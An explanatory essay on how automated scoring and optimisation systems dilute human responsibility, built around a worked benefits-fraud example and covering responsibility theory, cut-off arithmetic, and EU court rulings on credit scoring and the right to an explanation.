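# How automated decision systems dilute human responsibility, and whether hard execution boundaries prevent it

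## What it takes to be responsible for an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that gives a score or recommendation to the person who does. Banks use these systems to grant credit, tax offices to choose which returns to inspect, and welfare agencies to look for fraud. They let an organisation apply one rule to thousands of cases at little cost per case. They also put a lot of software and many people between any one official and the outcome, so when a system harms someone, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades. One proposed remedy is a hard technical barrier that blocks a consequential action until someone with authority permits it.

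Suppose a benefits agency buys a fraud model from a vendor. The model gives every claim a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the claim is fraudulent. The agency suspends payment when the score reaches a cut-off, t, which a manager has set at 0.80. One month a claimant's employer reports the same wages twice. Her income appears to double, the model scores her claim at 0.83, and a caseworker confirms the suspension in a batch of sixty that takes an hour. Although the claimant has done nothing wrong, she goes seven weeks without money and falls behind on her rent.

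She asks who is responsible and gets five answers, all of them true. The vendor sold a scoring model and had no say in what the agency does at any score. The data team passed on the wage records as they arrived and chose neither the model nor the cut-off. The manager set the cut-off t for the whole caseload and never saw her file. The caseworker had a minute per file and a screen showing a name and a score, and refusing would only have sent the file to a colleague with the same screen. The minister approved an anti-fraud programme but no particular suspension.

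### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the trouble is that the word "responsibility" has several senses. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four, each with its own conditions.

Causal responsibility is the weakest kind. A person has it if their act or omission was a necessary element of some set of conditions jointly sufficient for the outcome. The duplicate wage record, a model that reacts to jumps in income, a cut-off of 0.80 and a confirming click were together enough to stop the payment. If the cut-off t had been 0.85, the rest would not have been enough, so the manager who set it is a cause. By the same test, so are the employer and the model. The test is deliberately easy to meet, and meeting it does not determine whether anyone is to blame.

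Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties attached to a position. The caseworker's job description may well include "check each suspension". Porter and colleagues argue that a role duty is fair only if it is clear, suits its context, is feasible and does not conflict with the person's other duties. Checking sixty files in an hour does not look feasible, so the job description is weak grounds for holding the caseworker responsible.

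Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In negligence, for instance, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable without being at fault.

Moral responsibility has two layers. An outcome is attributable to a person if they are its author, and others may then fairly ask them for reasons. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect. A model can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold, with most of the literature, that it cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. "The system did it" may therefore be a true statement about cause, but it doesn't answer the claimant's question about who is responsible.

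Accountability differs from all four. In public life it means a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others who can question it and impose consequences. The minister may have to account to parliament for a suspension that was not her fault, while an engineer at the vendor who built the model carelessly may never be questioned about it. Liability does not guarantee accountability, since an agency can pay compensation without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that several writers on computing have made answerability central for this reason.

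### Control and knowledge

Whether an outcome is morally attributable to someone who helped to cause it depends mainly on two conditions. The control condition requires that the person acted voluntarily, without undue pressure, and could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Both go back to Aristotle, who treated compulsion and ignorance as the two standard excuses. The conditions apply to the five people in the benefits case as follows.

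| Who | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Over the model; none over t or the suspension | Knew that some scores would be wrong; knew nothing of this claim |
| Data team | Over the wage feed, and could have filtered out duplicates | Did not know that this record was a duplicate |
| Manager | Over t | Could estimate how many honest claimants t would catch, but not which |
| Caseworker | Almost none, since a refusal moved the file to a colleague | Saw a name and a score, and no wage record |
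| Minister | Over the whole programme, including the power to stop it | Knew little of how it worked |

The people who control the rule know nothing about the case, and the person closest to the case has hardly any control and little knowledge.

Some of these excuses are weaker than they sound. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was probable are not excused because they didn't foresee a particular subordinate making it. By this standard the manager's "I never saw her file" fails, because anyone who sets a cut-off on a probability should expect to catch some honest people. The data team's excuse depends on whether duplicate filings are a familiar fault in wage data. If they are, the team should have looked for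 them.

If the caseworker could be excused because a colleague would have confirmed the suspension anyway, so could each colleague in turn, and nobody would count as having caused it. Thompson avoids this by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been available to replace it. The caseworker is a cause by this test, but control still depends on which alternatives were realistically open, and perhaps the only one was to complain about the batch size.

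Responsibility also depends a good deal on how we describe the outcome. Everyone who might be responsible for this woman's seven weeks without money can offer some defence, but the manager is responsible for choosing a cut-off that would foreseeably suspend a certain number of honest claimants. Porter and colleagues make the same point about radiology, where a clinician can be responsible for acting on a system's diagnosis without being responsible for the threshold at which it classifies an image as high-risk.

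### Dilution, gaps and misplaced blame

Writers on automated systems often run together three results that need different cures.

The benefits case, as it stands, shows responsibility dilution. Several people meet the conditions for responsibility for some part of the outcome, but there are so many people and parts that each person's share looks too small to answer for.

A responsibility gap occurs when nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, although it seems that somebody should answer for the outcome. The example would contain such a gap if the model retrained itself every night and one night began to treat a harmless pattern as fraud, in a way that no competent person could have foreseen.

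Blame is misplaced when the agency disciplines the caseworker, who had little real control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the caseworker's position a "moral crumple zone".

One way to close a gap is to put a human in the loop so that there is always someone to hold responsible. Porter and colleagues warn that this can be plainly unfair to that person, who may lack the control and knowledge the role presupposes. Such misplaced blame can also hide dilution, because once the agency has punished the caseworker, there is less pressure on anyone to examine the cut-off.

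### Many hands, before and after computers

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) is the classic evidence that people act less when others share responsibility. The two psychologists sat each student alone in a room for what they described as an intercom discussion of college life, but the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker, who had earlier mentioned being prone to seizures, began to choke and beg for help. By the end of the fit, 85% of the students who believed they alone could hear it had left the room to report it, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. The average response times were 52, 93 and 166 seconds, respectively.

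The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), and the percentages for individual listeners understate the victim's chance of getting help from a group. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With the figures for the end of the fit, this gives 0.85 for one listener, 1 − 0.38² = 0.86 for two and 1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84 for five. The extra listeners almost make up for each one being less likely to help, but the victim waits longer. After 45 seconds, a lone listener would have helped in about half of cases, and the groups of five in none.

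That arithmetic holds only if people judge independently, but the staff of a benefits agency all look at the same score, and if it misleads one of them it will probably mislead the next. Another of Darley and Latané's findings applies more directly. Students in the larger groups said they had known others were listening but that it had made no difference to them. So an official's sincere report of feeling fully responsible is poor evidence that sharing responsibility has had no effect. The experiment is a limited model of bureaucracy, though, because it measured whether bystanders acted, not how much blame they deserved. It also could not separate the possible explanations, which include feeling less pressure to act, expecting a smaller share of the blame, and assuming that someone else was already helping.

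*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) gave the corresponding problem for organisations its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. He argued that both distort the notion of responsibility because they ignore what particular people did and could have known. He preferred to test each individual's excuses, as above. In later work he concedes that this approach has a limit, because the harm may exceed the sum of the faults even after every official who erred has received a share of the blame.

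Indiana University's *Who is responsible* sets out the view that responsibility does not come in shares. Each person who joins in a stoning is fully responsible for the death. Likewise, if a million people knowingly act together to kill someone by each dropping a grain of sand, each is fully guilty, because otherwise no one would be guilty of the killing. On this view, the only things that can be diluted are people's sense of responsibility and the willingness of others to enforce it. But the argument depends heavily on people acting "knowingly". The stone-throwers share a purpose, whereas the data team and the manager had no common plan to suspend an honest claimant, and it seems wrong to call each of them fully responsible for it. Dilution in the agency is probably both a real division of responsibility for a harm nobody intended and a feeling that one's own part hardly counts.

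Computers gave people new excuses for avoiding responsibility. In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability. The first is the problem of many hands. The second is bugs, which developers can present as unavoidable. The third is the computer as scapegoat, where people blame the machine as though it were a moral actor. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a firm holds the rights to its software but is not held liable for its failures. The benefits agency could provide an example of each. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited these barriers for a society run on algorithms and judged that the work of restoring accountability was still incomplete.

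In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a rule or procedure that takes a decision away from anyone a complainant can reach. The claimant's caseworker cannot change the cut-off, and nobody who can change it is there to hear the complaint. This is primarily a failure of accountability, and it can happen even where a philosopher would readily say that the manager is responsible.

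### The responsibility gap and its critics

Thompson and Nissenbaum addressed cases with too many candidates for responsibility, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines could leave none. He starts from the condition that a responsible agent must have control, which for him includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives in light of them. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in the operating manual what it will do, and an operator who runs it accordingly takes over control and responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. A machine that learns in use breaks this arrangement because it alters its own rules after delivery, so no manual can list what it will do.

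Matthias's best-known example is a lift system that learns the traffic of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will approach the shortest average waiting time in the long run, but the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it.

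Another of Matthias's examples works less well. A program detects lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and its makers have tuned it to almost never miss a cancer, which causes more false alarms. Matthias excuses the programmer for the false alarms because this was the best anyone could do. But the programmer knew there would be false alarms and chose them over missed cancers. A good reason can remove the blame for that choice, but the choice is still the programmer's. Matthias can conclude otherwise because he sets statistical knowledge aside. He writes that knowing nearly all lifts run close to their optimum does not guarantee against an error, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. Much of the later dispute is about whether he is right. Someone who knowingly releases a system with a 3% error rate can certainly foresee that it will harm some people,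 even without knowing which ones.

The Irish Times (2023) reports that the paper drew little attention when it appeared but is now at the centre of a lively debate. Quite a few participants think the responsibility gap is illusory. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that either no one is to blame for the harm, so no blame is missing, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Johannes Himmelreich, writing about military robots, argues that the commander who deploys them keeps enough control to be responsible for what they do. Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists.

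According to Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can arise, but only where nobody's carelessness or malice caused the harm, and he sees little reason to worry about them. On Königs's view, anyone who was negligent remains blameworthy, however autonomous the machine is. Champagne replies that this is incoherent because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it is bad, just as one cannot call something a calamity and say it bothers nobody. This reply seems too quick, since it shows at most that Königs should have picked another word for a harm that nobody could have prevented. Champagne also concedes that only autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, produces a gap. A fraud model has no such autonomy, so by Champagne's own standard the benefits agency has no responsibility gap.

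The sceptics therefore seem to be largely right about systems like the agency's. Somebody chose the model, somebody set t, and both could have foreseen wrongful suspensions. But "designers and deployers remain answerable" only identifies a class of people, which in the benefits case has at least four members, each pointing at the others. This is still the problem of many hands, even if someone among them must be responsible. The sceptics don't explain how indirect blame divides among these people or who will actually hold them to account, so people can be responsible for a harm in theory without ever having to answer for it. And a manager who does answer for an error rate has still not told the claimant why her case was one of the errors.

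Thompson proposes that an organisation should designate particular people in advance to oversee its structure, and hold them accountable if they fail to correct its defects, because searching for culprits afterwards tends to turn up too many people with too little responsibility each. The overseers must be independent and well informed, so that they cannot be excused on grounds of compulsion or ignorance.

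A hard execution boundary applies a related idea to single actions. It is a control outside the model that stops an action from taking effect unless stated conditions hold or a person with authority has permitted it. In the earlier example, the benefits agency could not suspend a payment because of a score, whatever the value of t, until such a person had authorised that suspension. The claim to be tested is that hard execution boundaries keep responsibility from being diluted. That is true only if the person who gives permission has real control over the action and enough knowledge to judge it, and the people who built the model and set the cut-off are still answerable for their part.

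## How scores and cut-offs turn decisions into error rates

The manager in the benefits example chose a cut-off of 0.80, which led to thousands of suspensions. One was of the woman whose wages an employer had reported twice, though the manager never decided to suspend her specifically.

People make choices at every step between the data and the suspension. The agency first decides what the model should look for. A model trained on all past overpayments learns to find honest mistakes as well as fraud, while one trained only on convictions learns nothing from frauds that nobody prosecuted. The data team chooses which records to use and how thoroughly to clean them. The vendor chooses the method that turns those records into a score, and the manager sets the cut-off, t. Finally, someone decides what happens to a claim that reaches t. The agency could stop the payment that day, or write to the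 claimant and wait two weeks for a reply. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes more generally how need becomes a predicted cost, merit becomes a score and opportunity becomes an eligibility threshold. Each of these conversions involves a judgement about what matters, even though it looks technical.

A score also describes a group more than a person. If a score of 0.83 is accurate, 83 of every 100 claims that receive it are fraudulent and 17 are honest. All 100 have the same score, so any rule that suspends claims at 0.83 also suspends the 17 honest ones.

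### The value judgement inside a cut-off

Suppose that p is an accurate probability that a claim is fraudulent. Let C_FP be the cost of suspending an honest claimant (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of paying a fraudulent claim (a false negative), and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Suspending the claim then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the claimant is honest with probability 1 − p. Paying it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. An agency that wants the lowest expected cost should suspend when

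(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and rearranging this gives the cut-off:

p ≥ t, where t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost of a wrongful suspension : cost of a missed fraud | Cut-off t | Honest people per 100 claims scoring exactly t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 0.20 | 80 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 10 |

A manager who sets the cut-off is choosing a row of this table, even if they think of it as a technical setting. The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by a cut-off, which is t / (1 − t). At 0.80, the manager is treating a wrongful suspension as four times as bad as a missed fraud. If the manager had considered it five times as bad, the cut-off would have been 0.833, and the claimant, who scored 0.83, would have kept her money.

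The cut-off, t, depends on whose costs the agency counts. Suppose a missed fraud costs it £800, and reinstating a wrongly suspended claim costs £50 in staff time. If the agency counts only its own costs, t = 50/850, or about 0.06, and it should suspend almost anyone who looks slightly unusual. If it also counts £3,150 for the claimant's rent arrears and weeks without money, a wrongful suspension costs £3,200 and t rises to 0.80, even though the data and the model are the same.

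The cut-off also depends on the action it triggers. A letter asking the claimant to explain her wages does far less harm to an honest person than a suspension, so the agency could reasonably send the letter at a score of 0.20 but suspend no one below 0.80. An agency with a single cut-off and a single severe action lacks that option because somebody chose to give it up.

Some organisations state such judgements openly. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) sets out a protocol from Santander's AI lab for deciding which bank jobs to automate. The protocol scores each job for four kinds of risk, restricts automation if any score reaches 0.70, and applies a tighter limit of 0.60 to the weighted average. The lab's own experts set the weights by consensus, and the paper acknowledges that these encode a governance choice. It defends the uniform 0.70 cut-off as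 treating the same score identically for every kind of risk. But it also describes the loss of expert know-how as effectively irreversible and the loss of public trust as the most recoverable of the four. The scores are not probabilities, so the formula above doesn't strictly apply, but it is hard to see why the cut-off should be the same when overlooking one risk means a permanent loss and overlooking another means a recoverable one.

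### The benefits agency's error rate

Suppose the agency handles 100,000 claims a month, of which 2% are fraudulent. At the manager's cut-off, the model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Suspended | Paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 people suspended, 4,900 (about 75%) are innocent. There are 49 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so wrongly suspending 5% of the honest claimants affects more people than correctly suspending most of the fraudulent ones. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same model with the same cut-off would produce 8,000 correct suspensions and 4,500 wrongful ones, and 36% of the people suspended would be innocent.

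Given these figures, the scores must be far too high. If they were accurate, every claim suspended at the 0.80 cut-off would have at least an 80% chance of being fraudulent, and no more than about 20% of the claimants affected would be innocent.

This can happen if the vendor trains the model on a file in which half the claims are fraudulent. The vendor might do this because a file with two frauds in every hundred claims has too few examples of fraud for the model to learn from. In the half-and-half file, the model flags 80 of every 100 frauds and 5 of every 100 honest claims, so 80 of every 85 flagged claims, or 94%, are fraudulent. The vendor can truthfully report the 94%, although only 25% of flagged claims in the agency's caseload are fraudulent. If the scores are accurate for the half-and-half file, dividing the odds of fraud by 49 corrects them for the caseload. The claimant's score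 of 0.83 then becomes a probability of about 9%. To suspend only people with at least an 80% chance of fraud, the manager would have had to set the cut-off on the vendor's scale at about 0.995.

The manager considers a wrongful suspension four times as bad as a missed fraud, so the mistake is large by the manager's own values. If a missed fraud counts as 1 unit of harm, the total with the system is 400 + (4 × 4,900) = 20,000 units a month, compared with 2,000 if nobody were suspended. The policy is better than doing nothing only if a missed fraud is more than three times as bad as a wrongful suspension.

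This case also shows how responsibility gets diluted. The vendor knew what was in the training file and the manager knew roughly how common fraud was, but the error could be seen only by someone who put the two facts together. Neither has much of an excuse, because the vendor could have stated the proportion of frauds in the file, and the manager could have investigated a sample of the first month's suspensions and counted how many people were innocent. Both would be responsible under Thompson's standard, which does not excuse negligent ignorance.

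### Does a harm accepted as a rate have an author?

When the manager sets the cut-off, there is no particular victim to think about. By the time there is one, the only person making a decision is a caseworker with a minute to spend on the file. The manager didn't want any honest claimant to lose money and would be glad to hear of each one who was spared. The term "false-positive rate" makes the harm look even more impersonal because it sounds like a property of the model. An honest claimant's loss can therefore seem like a misfortune rather than something anyone did to her.

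The conditions of control and knowledge lead to a different answer. If each honest claimant independently has a 5% chance of being flagged, the number of wrongful suspensions will fall between about 4,770 and 5,030 in 19 months out of 20. Few officials can predict the consequences of an ordinary decision so precisely. Matthias set aside this kind of statistical knowledge, but it was what the manager needed to choose t. The manager also had control, since raising t would have spared some of these claimants but would also have missed more frauds.

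Suppose instead that the agency drew 4,900 honest claimants by lottery each month and suspended them. The official who ordered the lottery would not know their names either, but everyone would still hold that official responsible for the harm. Unlike the lottery, which achieves nothing, the model catches 1,600 frauds. That difference could justify the manager's choice, or at least reduce the blame for it, but the manager still made the choice.

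A cut-off may make it easier to tell who is responsible for errors. Caseworkers who judge claims without a model also suspend honest people, but no one chose their error rate and probably no one knows it. Whoever sets a cut-off decides thousands of cases at once. That responsibility becomes diluted if the organisation then treats the cut-off as a technical parameter and sends complaints to the caseworkers.

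The rate doesn't explain why this woman was one of the 4,900, and it doesn't show how the agency spreads the harm. If every honest claimant had an independent 5% chance of losing their payments each month, 46% of them would lose their payments at least once in a year. If the errors fell on the same people every month, perhaps those with several employers, 5% would lose their payments repeatedly and the rest never would. Both patterns produce the same monthly table. The manager could find out which one the agency has, and is responsible for the pattern as well as the total.

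### One choice or a hundred thousand?

The manager sets a rule for 100,000 claims, while the caseworker confirms the suspension of a single person. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that this difference can change which choice is right. An artificial agent that cannot bear moral responsibility acts as a proxy for some human, but it is often unclear which one. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The artificial agent may stand in for a "low-level" agent, such as a user or the person who used to make each decision, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who controls a great many decisions at once.

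Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send its one team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved at the second accident is 1.5, so a system that maximises expected value always sends the team there. She thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this choice would be neither irrational nor immoral.

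Now suppose a designer has to make 100 such choices at once, with independent outcomes. The cautious rule saves exactly 100 people. The risky rule saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance that it saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%, so caution looks unreasonable at this scale.

She gets a similar result for a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might reasonably stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill about 300 people, and changing lanes would kill about 200.

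Designers therefore have to decide whose view of the problem to adopt. Thoma argues that a system acting as a proxy for low-level agents should sometimes avoid risk as they would. Designers could let users choose their own risk settings, or could adopt the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person might hold. This respects reasonable disagreement about risk, but will almost certainly lead to worse results overall. If the system is a proxy for high-level agents, it should maximise expected value in each case, as the standard design approach already does. More people will then survive, but companies or governments will impose choices that many of those affected would not have made, in areas where individuals used to decide for themselves.

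The appeal to aggregates is weaker when the risky rule's expected advantage is small. Thoma also considers a rescue in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%, so the expected number saved is 1.02. Over 100 such choices, the risky rule would still do worse than the cautious one about 46% of the time, and it would take more than 25,000 choices to bring that below 1%. The appeal also depends on the outcomes being independent, as Thoma stipulates. At the benefits agency, one large employer could submit its whole payroll twice and cause thousands of wrongful suspensions in the same week.

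The cost-minimising cut-off reflects the high-level view, because it is based only on expected costs across the whole caseload. A caseworker with time to consider one claimant might refuse to stop anyone's income on an 83% probability, and on Thoma's account this need not be a mistake. She concludes that this conflict makes it harder to say that designers and users share responsibility. It seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a tough choice that makes sense only in the aggregate, or a designer responsible for the extra deaths that cautious users' preferences cause.

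This is a problem if everyone is supposed to share responsibility for the same thing. It is less serious if the manager is responsible for the error rate and the caseworker for how carefully they handled the file. But if the agency asks the caseworker to justify a suspension whose only justification is statistical, the caseworker has no answer to give.

### SCHUFA and the split between scorer and lender

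The vendor in the benefits example says that it only sold a scoring model. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on a similar defence in a credit dispute involving SCHUFA. This private German company estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the estimates to lenders. It places each person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has.

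The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

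The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If producing a score was only preparation for the lender's decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA. But the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit.

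The judges were trying to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender's action had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the claimant that information, and the lender would have owed it but could not have supplied it, because lenders generally don't have it. The ruling puts the duty on the company that knows how the score is calculated. It also means that such scoring is unlawful in principle unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

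The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Oddly, this means SCHUFA can be making a decision when it sends a score to one lender but not when it sends the same score to another. The result is still fairly reasonable, because a company that knows its customers nearly always follow its scores can foresee how a low score will affect someone. The benefits vendor might still escape this reasoning if the agency runs the model on its own data, because the agency then both produces the score and acts on it, and cannot shift responsibility to a second organisation.

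### The right to an explanation

A right to information is of little use if a company can satisfy it with a misleading answer. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court hearing her case suspected that this account did not match the assessment behind the refusal. Its expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula, her value for each factor and other people's scores for comparison.

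The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. It may be acceptable to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies people access to such material.

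To give the woman in the benefits example an explanation of this sort, the agency would have to tell her something like, "If your recorded income had been half as high, your score would have been below 0.80 and we would have continued to pay you." She would spot the duplicate wages at once. She would also learn that the cut-off is 0.80, but not why the manager chose it or how many honest people it catches. The right to an explanation makes individual errors easier to correct, but the agency could correct hers without changing its error rate.

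### When does a lender draw strongly on a score?

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that German courts have since disagreed about how much a person must prove. Several regional courts of first instance took a broad view. The court in Bayreuth, for example, presumed from SCHUFA's central position in the credit market that its scores determine lenders' decisions, and left it to SCHUFA to show otherwise. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich rejected any general presumption and required specific evidence that the score had determined the particular decision.

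The difference affects whether people get an explanation. In LG Bayreuth (2025), the regional court held that the claimant was entitled to know which data had affected her score and with what weight, and that trade secrecy did not prevent this. Earlier the same month, in LG München II (2025), another Bavarian regional court held that people have no right to learn the logic of a score when no automated decision has been made. It added that the company could rely on trade secrecy.

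The original SCHUFA dispute returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in November 2025 that the company had not adequately explained the claimant's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. She had first complained to the data protection commissioner more than seven years earlier.

Austria's highest administrative court has taken the narrower view. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided in June, a man wanted a credit agency to explain a score that a mail-order company had requested in 2019. The lower court had found it sufficient that such a company could automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments if the score was poor. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the judgment because the mere possibility that a company had relied on the score was not enough. The lower court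 had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about this man, or what effect it had on him.

This rule is sensible because a score that nobody acted on may have harmed nobody. But the lender is best placed to know how it used a score, and neither the applicant nor the credit agency may have any record of it. The SCHUFA judgment meant that applicants no longer had to get an explanation from a lender that did not have one. Under the stricter reading, they may still need evidence from the lender before the right to an explanation applies.

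The test also gives lenders a reason to change their procedures. PayTechLaw advises lenders who don't want the score to play a determining role to show that it was only one factor in an overall assessment, and suggests that documented human involvement may help. A lender could follow that advice by carefully reviewing each applicant's circumstances, or by having an employee confirm the score on a form.

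## How optimisation makes trade-offs that nobody states

A manager who sets a cut-off knows it exists. Many organisations instead give their software an objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise, and let the software search for the rule that does this best. An objective that covers more than one goal has to set how much of one the system will give up for another. Sometimes an engineer writes that figure down, but often it follows from other choices and nobody has worked it out.

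### Weights as exchange rates

The simplest way to combine two goods, G₁ and G₂, is to multiply each by a weight and add the results:

J = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂

A system that maximises J will give up one unit of G₂ whenever it gets more than w₂/w₁ units of G₁ in return, so the ratio of the weights is an exchange rate between G₁ and G₂.

Suppose the benefits agency drops its fixed cut-off and uses software that works out how many claims to suspend each month. The most suspicious claims go first, so each further batch of suspensions contains fewer frauds for every honest person caught. Let h be the number of honest people suspended in a month, and let the value of the fraud stopped be F(h) = 18,000 × √h, in pounds. At h = 4,900 this gives £1.26 million, close to the £1.28 million that the old cut-off stopped (1,600 frauds at £800 each). An engineer subtracts £180 for each honest person suspended, so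 the software maximises

J = 18,000√h − 180h

| Honest people suspended | Fraud stopped | Deduction at £180 each | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | £540,000 | £162,000 | £378,000 |
| 2,500 | £900,000 | £450,000 | £450,000 |
| 4,900 | £1,260,000 | £882,000 | £378,000 |

J is highest when h, the number of honest people suspended, is 2,500. The engineer who set the weight at £180 may never have seen that number. For any weight w, J is highest at h = (9,000/w)², so doubling the weight cuts the number of honest people suspended to a quarter. The weight has enough influence to deserve some discussion, but it is one line among thousands in a program.

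Weights can also look fairer than they are. Suppose the engineer doesn't want to put a price on hardship and converts both measures to a scale from 0 to 1. The engineer divides the fraud stopped by the £1.6 million of fraud in the caseload, divides the honest people suspended by the 98,000 honest claimants, and gives the two results equal weight. Suspending all 98,000 honest claimants then counts as being as bad as missing all £1.6 million of fraud, so each wrongful suspension is valued at about £16. At that value, the software would keep suspending people until it had stopped all the fraud, and would suspend about 7,900 honest claimants a month in the process.

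### The price inside a limit

A manager who finds it distasteful to price a wrongful suspension might set a limit instead. The software must stop as much fraud as possible while suspending no more than b honest people a month. The instruction contains no exchange rate, but the solution has one. To find it, mathematicians write the problem as

L = F(h) − λ(h − b)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a charge for each unit of harm. At the best solution the slope of L with respect to h is zero, so λ equals the slope of F, which is 9,000/√h. More suspensions always stop more fraud over this range, so the software uses its whole allowance and h = b. With a limit of 2,500, λ = 9,000/50 = £180. If the manager raised the limit by one person, the agency would stop about £180 more fraud. By keeping the limit at 2,500, the manager turns that money down, and by not lowering it, accepts the last wrongful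 suspension for the same sum. The limit of 2,500 and the weight of £180 give the same policy.

| Limit on wrongful suspensions a month | Implied price of one more |
|---|---|
| 4,900 | £129 |
| 2,500 | £180 |
| 900 | £300 |
| 100 | £900 |
| 8 | £3,182 |

When the agency counted the claimant's arrears and weeks without money, it put the cost of a wrongful suspension at £3,200. That figure corresponds to a limit of about eight people a month. A manager could sincerely believe the £3,200 figure and still approve a limit of 2,500, without noticing that this limit implies a cost about one-eighteenth as large.

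The multiplier measures the effect of the limit for a given model and caseload, so it shouldn't be read as the manager's opinion. The limit may just be the number of complaints that the staff can handle. The price can also change when nobody's values have. If a better model stopped twice as much fraud at every value of h, the implied price at the same limit would rise to £360. But standard optimisation software can usually report the multiplier along with the solution, so a manager who doesn't know the price could have asked for it.

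A limit also differs from a weight in that harm doesn't affect the system's choice until it reaches the limit. Suppose the agency can buy either of two models. One stops £900,000 of fraud and suspends 2,500 honest people, while the other stops £899,000 and suspends 500. Both satisfy the limit, so an optimiser set only to maximise the fraud stopped picks the first, which wrongly suspends 2,000 more people to stop another £1,000 of fraud.

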